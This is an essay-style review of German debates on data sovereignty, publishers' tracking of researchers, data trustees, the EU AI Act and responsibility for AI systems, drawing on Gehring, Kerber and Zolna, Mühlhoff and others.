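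Gehring's account shows that the economics ministry's 2016 paper gave them good reason for suspicion. Augsberg replies that data sovereignty preserves the basic ideas of data protection under new technical conditions. He argues that the current rules require institutions to collect as little data as possible for a purpose fixed in advance, while large-scale analysis finds patterns that nobody could have predicted. He also wants the law to stop treating certain kinds of data as sensitive by nature, because companies constantly recombine data and put them into new contexts.

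The first point describes a real conflict, but it does not show that the analysis should take priority. The second could justify more protection as easily as less. If a retailer can guess from shopping data that a customer is pregnant, the law might protect the shopping data more strictly and protect the medical file as much as before. Augsberg asks for bans on misuse and discrimination, but the authorities are right to want the new safeguards in place before anyone removes the old ones.

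Anne Riechert, a data protection lawyer who belonged to the project group, doubts that the law needs the new term. Since December 2021, German law has required websites to obtain consent before they store or read information on a user's device, with some exceptions. The authorities add that scrolling down a page does not count as consent. The statute and its interpretation thus protect users without any theory of sovereignty. Riechert sees a possible use for the term where people help to shape the processing of their data, rather than just having someone check it for them.

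On the first objection, "data sovereignty" seems useful as a name for powers that data protection law does not yet provide, but a bad substitute for the powers it already provides.

### Who carries the burden?

Even a sincere promise of sovereignty can leave people with more work. Seidel welcomed a shift towards the individual and spoke of a democracy of individual cases instead of mass cases. Kerber and Zolna show why this would serve most people badly. They compare data sovereignty with consumer sovereignty, the economists' idea that buyers steer the market through free and well-informed choices, and find that the conditions for such choices are largely missing.

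People do not know who collects which data, and they cannot estimate what a company might do with a combined profile in ten years. Reading every privacy policy would take so much time that clicking "accept" is often rational. Companies also design their screens to exploit known weaknesses in human judgment, with misleading options or a brightly coloured consent button. Large platforms can test many versions on their users and keep the one that works best. If a service has no real competitor, even a perfectly informed user can only accept its terms or go without it.

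Education will not solve this. Riechert points out that even people with good digital skills usually cannot make better decisions than a complex automated system, and she would rather rely on inspections, certificates and quality seals. Others hope that data trustees, intermediaries that manage access to data on people's behalf, will help, but in 2022 Kerber and Zolna saw no profitable business model for them.

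Augsberg and Gehring reply that responsibility must lie with many actors, including companies and the state. Augsberg adds that individuals can take responsibility for their data only if the state first creates suitable conditions. This reply is sound but general. Kerber and Zolna suggest more specifically that if consent cannot be made to work, lawmakers should use it less. Lawmakers could permit some uses directly, such as certain research, and prohibit others outright. Individuals would decide less for themselves, but many would be better protected. This is compatible with popular sovereignty, since an elected parliament would make the rules, though anyone who takes sovereignty to mean maximum personal choice will dislike it.

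### Companies and the state

Calling citizens sovereign can also flatter them while the companies keep control. Augsberg and Gehring acknowledge this in the introduction, where they write that data corporations must not be the only ones allowed to be "creative" with data, and that companies sometimes obtain data by trickery. But they do not examine how the corporations make their money. Kerber and Zolna do, tracing the profits of Google and Facebook to advertising that depends on users' data. The other chapters explain the word "sovereignty" in much more detail than they explain the firms that limit it.

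The political scientists Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel worry more about the state. They place digital sovereignty in the history of attempts to govern the internet, in which China and Russia use the idea to justify state control. In *Digitale Souveränität* (2020), Pohle urged Europeans to distance themselves from such states and to emphasise all citizens' capacity for democratic self-determination. Thiel warned that demands for sovereignty could unintentionally help governments introduce new controls.

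Gehring answers that they have mistaken one strand of the debate for the whole. People in Germany who hear the word "sovereignty" are more likely to think of taking part in politics than of rivalry between nations. They feel powerless online, see laws go unenforced and want elected politicians back in charge. Gehring sees this as a demand for digital *citoyenneté*, or active citizenship. A 2023 interview with Gehring, listed by ZEVEDI, is headlined "Net anarchy strengthens the strong, the ruthless, the loud".

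Gehring is right that a weak state does not make people free if private companies fill the gap. The claim about what citizens think is less well supported, because the chapter's evidence consists mostly of government papers, speeches and scholarly articles, with no survey of the public. Pohle and Thiel had also acknowledged that Germans connect digital sovereignty with individual self-determination more than others do. They warn about what governments may do with a popular word, and that risk remains even if the public has good intentions.

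Mollen, Piétron and Rohde (2026), in *Von Souveränität zu Selbstbestimmung*, see "massive" gaps in the debate on digital sovereignty and prefer to speak of self-determination. They present strategies for digital infrastructure that serves the common good. On this point they are close to Gehring, who ends the chapter by insisting that mere protection is not self-determination. A citizen with excellent rights over her data still depends on systems that other people designed and can change.

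## Power through infrastructure, and the case of AI

Researchers depend on such systems every time they open a journal article online. The publisher's website records what they do, even though their library has paid for the article and data protection law covers them. In *Wissenschaftlertracking* ("Tracking Researchers"), Gehring (2021) warned that the big academic publishers now sell analyses of how researchers search, read and write, as well as articles. When someone reads an article in *Nature*, about 70 tracking tools, some from other companies, record who the reader is, where they click and how fast they type.

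Gehring was commenting on *Datentracking in der Wissenschaft* (2021), in which a committee of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, described the practice. A much longer essay by Gehring appeared in Schimank's *Open Access* (2023), a volume on changes in academic publishing. The essay treats tracking as a small, visible part of a much larger problem. Gehring admits that most of the examples are anecdotes from Gehring's own work, so they don't show how common the problems are. But they show in detail how a data infrastructure, meaning the shared systems, standards and institutions through which people collect, store, link and use data, can govern the people who work with it.

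### Forms, licences and back lists

Gehring does not sort these anecdotes into types, but most of them concern standards, access rules or dependence.

Standards determine what people can record. Authors who publish with a large publishing house have to enter keywords, an email address, their university and often an ORCID number, which identifies a researcher worldwide, on its website. They can't continue if they leave a required field blank, though nobody has given them an order and they have nobody to argue with. In the English version of the panopticon chapter, *The Inverted Eye* (2017), Gehring writes that we mostly "routinely recognize what has to be done so that everything is correct".

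A form field can even affect what a university calls itself. TU Darmstadt had decided to keep its German name in English texts. Its library found that this hurt the university in international rankings, so the leadership wanted everyone to write "Technical University Darmstadt", which Gehring considers clumsy English. After a heated senate debate, the leadership offered to accept "TU Darmstadt" as well.

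Gehring compares the ORCID number to an identity card, because it makes the person findable along with the work, and because others could in theory attach data about reading and reviewing to it. The comparison is too hard on ORCID itself, since researchers register their own accounts, choose what the public can see and can close them. The compulsion comes from publishers and funders that require the number.

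Once managers can count publications, they can also reward them. The university promised Gehring's institute a postdoctoral post for two years if it published a certain percentage more with journals and publishers on an agreed list. The philosophers had helped to write the list, resolved not to change how they worked, and easily reached the target. Gehring later noticed having published more than they otherwise would have and written fewer reviews. Foucault's "governmentality" fits this well, because everyone was free to ignore the offer. Gehring still found the game humiliating.

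Access rules determine who can use what, and in which form. Gehring once asked the library to borrow a printed copy of a 400-page book from elsewhere. The library already had a licence for the e-book, so an embarrassed librarian had to refuse and suggested getting a doctor's certificate for an eye complaint. When Gehring writes for journals and edited volumes, she often first sees the contract with the proofs, when the deadline is close and she can respond only by clicking.

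Dependence makes it hard to leave. When the Dutch publisher Brill took over a small German press in 2020, it acquired a series of essays on literature and philosophy that Gehring co-edited. Brill wanted to raise the price of a volume from about 20 to 110 euros and sell it only to libraries. The editors took the next volume to another small press, which charges 19.90 euros, but they had to leave the first 20 volumes with Brill, which owns the rights.

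Siems, who works at the science ministry of Baden-Württemberg, calls the wider condition "vendor lock-in". Publishers buy up alternatives that researchers have developed and try to become indispensable for running science. Elsewhere, Siems borrows an example from the geographers Rob Kitchin and Martin Dodge, who point out that an airport check-in hall becomes a chaotic waiting room when the server fails. Kitchin and Dodge analyse such places as a *dispositif*, Foucault's word for a working arrangement of rules, devices and knowledge.

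Gehring insists that the universities helped to build the trap, although in her account only the publishers planned it. University libraries could not develop equally good services as quickly as the companies did, and science policy promoted digital publishing without a realistic goal.

### Would a data trustee help?

Libraries used to do much of what people now expect from a data trustee. They stood between readers and publishers, and only the library knew how people used its printed books. In 1998 Göttingen's university library published principles for digital licences. One required full anonymity for readers, and the next required a count of how often people used each product. Gehring sees this count as the start of a joint monitoring business.

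Gehring writes that the library is now a kind of sluice. It negotiates the licence, but the reader's click creates a relationship with the publisher, for which the library takes no responsibility. Readers hardly know this and still trust the library. Ludwig (2024), a librarian in Hanover, confirms part of this account in *Perspektive der Bibliotheken*. Ludwig reports that libraries routinely protect usage data in their own systems but find this difficult on publishers' platforms, and that tracking is an unwelcome subject in licence negotiations.

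The comparison with a trustee and the following example are inferences from Gehring's account. A trustee could run the login for all German universities. It would confirm to the publisher that a reader has access, send a random number in place of the reader's name, and delete the link between name and number after a day. The trustee would set a standard by choosing which fields to pass on, and make access rules by deciding who may query its records. After a few years no university could easily leave, because every catalogue would rely on the trustee's login. The trustee would then be infrastructure with the same kinds of power as the publishers.

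Since September 2023, EU law has barred such intermediaries from using the data for their own purposes. This addresses the risk that a trustee will exploit the data, but it does little to stop an uncooperative publisher from putting tracking tools in the article page and recognising the reader's device. The trustee could prevent this only if publishers had to accept its conditions.

Gaia-X, which the German and French governments launched to give Europe common rules for cloud services, has a similar weakness. The rules were meant to let customers combine providers and switch between them, but a company can follow shared rules and still be the one that everybody needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the project.

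A trustee also has to speak for somebody, and DEAL, the German research organisations' joint negotiations with Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, shows how difficult this is. The German Rectors' Conference, which leads the talks, says that about 600 institutions have given it a mandate. Gehring replies that university leaders agreed on behalf of their staff without asking them. In 2021 Gehring demanded that the negotiators renegotiate protection against tracking, with researchers taking part, and complained that the DFG committee's call for new laws distracted from why libraries, the DFG and DEAL had not protected their readers.

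On this point the committee seems to have been right. Mittermaier, a librarian who studied data protection in publishers' contracts, finds that negotiators often cannot secure more than the law already requires. If so, better bargaining would have achieved little without better law. KER, a body in Bavaria's library network, advises libraries to mark certain special cases in their database directory and point them out to readers, but a researcher who needs the article will probably click anyway.

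### Gehring and Wendt on the AI Act

Gehring discussed the regulation of AI in ZEVEDI's *Der AI Act der EU* (March 2024), an episode of the podcast *Digitalgespräch*. The guest was Domenik Wendt, a professor of business and European law in Frankfurt. Gehring mostly asked questions, including whether business, science or politics had done most of the thinking in the expert group that helped to prepare the law. Gehring also mentioned China as a metaphor for the dangers of surveillance by a state that can identify people and link their data.

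Gehring called it brave to apply a law to "almost a buzzword", since AI can mean robots, data analysis or the generation of text, and new techniques may follow. When the conversation turned to American surprise at Europe's confidence, Gehring argued against waiting until Europe has products of its own. Once somebody makes ChatGPT available anywhere in the world, it is present in Europe unless someone acts to stop it. For Gehring, the moment that matters is when citizens have to deal with the effects. Gehring takes a similar view of publishing software, which also reaches people before anyone has asked them.

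Wendt gives the legal analysis in the episode. The Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, places strict duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency about chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most of the rest unregulated. It doesn't cover military AI. Wendt was optimistic but saw an imbalance. Negotiators argued at length about identifying people live by camera, which they banned with exceptions, but hardly discussed identifying them later from recordings, which he considers comparably intrusive.

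Systems without a fixed use, such as GPT-4, did not fit this scheme. OpenAI released GPT-4 the night before a March 2023 conference at Wendt's university, where it came up in every break and almost every talk. The legislators had to add rules for such models to the 2021 draft.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. It leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which a working group was writing at the Commission's request. Wendt thought people underrated this. Parliament can require a high-risk system to be accurate, but engineers on a committee work out what a company must measure to prove it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Gehring did not pursue the point in the episode, but it supports an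 infrastructural view of power better than anything else the two discussed, because unfinished standards gave the Commission a reason to propose delaying rules that elected politicians had passed.

### AI as a technology for sorting people

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician in Osnabrück, calls AI a *Menschensortiertechnologie*, a technology for sorting people. Mühlhoff (2026) defended this description on Swiss television in *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*. There he also discussed the growing ties between technology companies and the state, and fascist tendencies around influential figures in AI.

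heise online's *Philosopher*, a report on one of his talks, explains the idea behind the label. Mühlhoff is concerned with "predictive power", the ability to infer unknown facts about anyone, for instance a mental illness from the way a person speaks. Once a company has trained a model, it can apply it to people who never agreed to anything. This is the external effect that Kerber and Zolna describe, and Gehring's work on medical reference groups led to much the same problem.

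Gehring and Mühlhoff differ about who drives the development. Gehring's essays on publishing describe many librarians, funders and university presidents who did not look closely at what they were signing. Mühlhoff names Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He traces the thinking of AI elites to transhumanism (the hope of using technology to overcome human biological limits) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future).

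Gehring finds ideology in friendlier words, such as "open" science and "visible" publications. Hardly anyone objects to them, so few people notice when openness means that companies get research data before the research is finished. She calls it irrational to claim that open science guarantees quality, because reviewers are already overloaded. The Council for Information Infrastructures, writing collectively in 2021, was more measured. It rejected any duty to release data for commercial use early in a project, and expected such a duty to make researchers share less with one another.

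Both accounts are needed, because Musk's beliefs don't explain why a German library that was short of time signed a licence without a privacy clause, and the shortage of time doesn't explain why investors put billions into AI models.

Mühlhoff's remedy goes further than Gehring's contracts. He and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want the law to restrict a trained model to its original purpose and require its owner to register it. An employer could not, for example, screen applicants with a model that a clinic had trained to detect depression from speech. This would protect people whose data nobody collected for training, which no licence between a library and a publisher can do. It would work less well for general-purpose models, which have no single original purpose, a difficulty the AI Act also ran into. Mühlhoff has little hope that having a human check each decision would help, because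 the people assigned to do so lack the time.

The sociologist Bianca Prietl combines Foucault with feminist criticism of science. She asks how seemingly neutral data carry existing hierarchies, such as those of gender, into new decisions. If a company that has mostly hired men trains a hiring program on its past appointments, the program may learn to favor men without anyone intending it. Gehring's complaints about forms and fields concern everyone who has to fill them in. Prietl's approach draws attention to the people a category serves worst, and it suggests a different remedy, which is to give them a say in choosing the categories.

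### Who answers for frontier AI?

The most capable general-purpose models seem a poor fit for "power without a sovereign". Only a few companies can afford to build them, and their executives decide what to train, when to release it and which requests it should refuse. Governments also make decisions that anyone can trace to them. Since 2022, for example, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

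Critics can therefore object that talk of infrastructure hides responsibility, because when "the system" harms someone, everyone involved can blame someone else. Gehring's 2023 essay is open to this charge, especially where Gehring writes that nobody sees everything and nobody thinks it all through. The 2021 article is less vulnerable because Gehring names the library association, the DFG, the federal research ministry and the Rectors' Conference. Gehring also notes that neither of the DEAL contracts signed by then protected readers, and thinks that researchers might even be able to sue their own university. Gehring sees no single ruler but still accuses big companies of deliberately attacking the integrity of scientific exchange.

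A defender of the infrastructural view can answer that even powerful companies depend on systems they don't fully control. An AI developer typically needs chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. It also needs electricity, data centres and text that millions of people wrote. Its engineers can't fully predict what a trained model will do, and if the company holds the model back, a competitor may release a similar one.

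All this is true and helps explain why a company acts as it does, but it excuses very little. A hospital that buys an AI system can't retrain it, but it can decide not to use it to rank patients. The developer can test the system and publish its error rates, even though it can't supervise every hospital. On the same reasoning, the AI Act gives separate duties to those who provide a system and those who use it. Responsibility then depends on what each party could have changed, and how easily. By that standard, the libraries deserve less blame than Gehring gave them in 2021, if Mittermaier is right about the contracts. The publishers deserve more, because they could simply have switched the tracking off.
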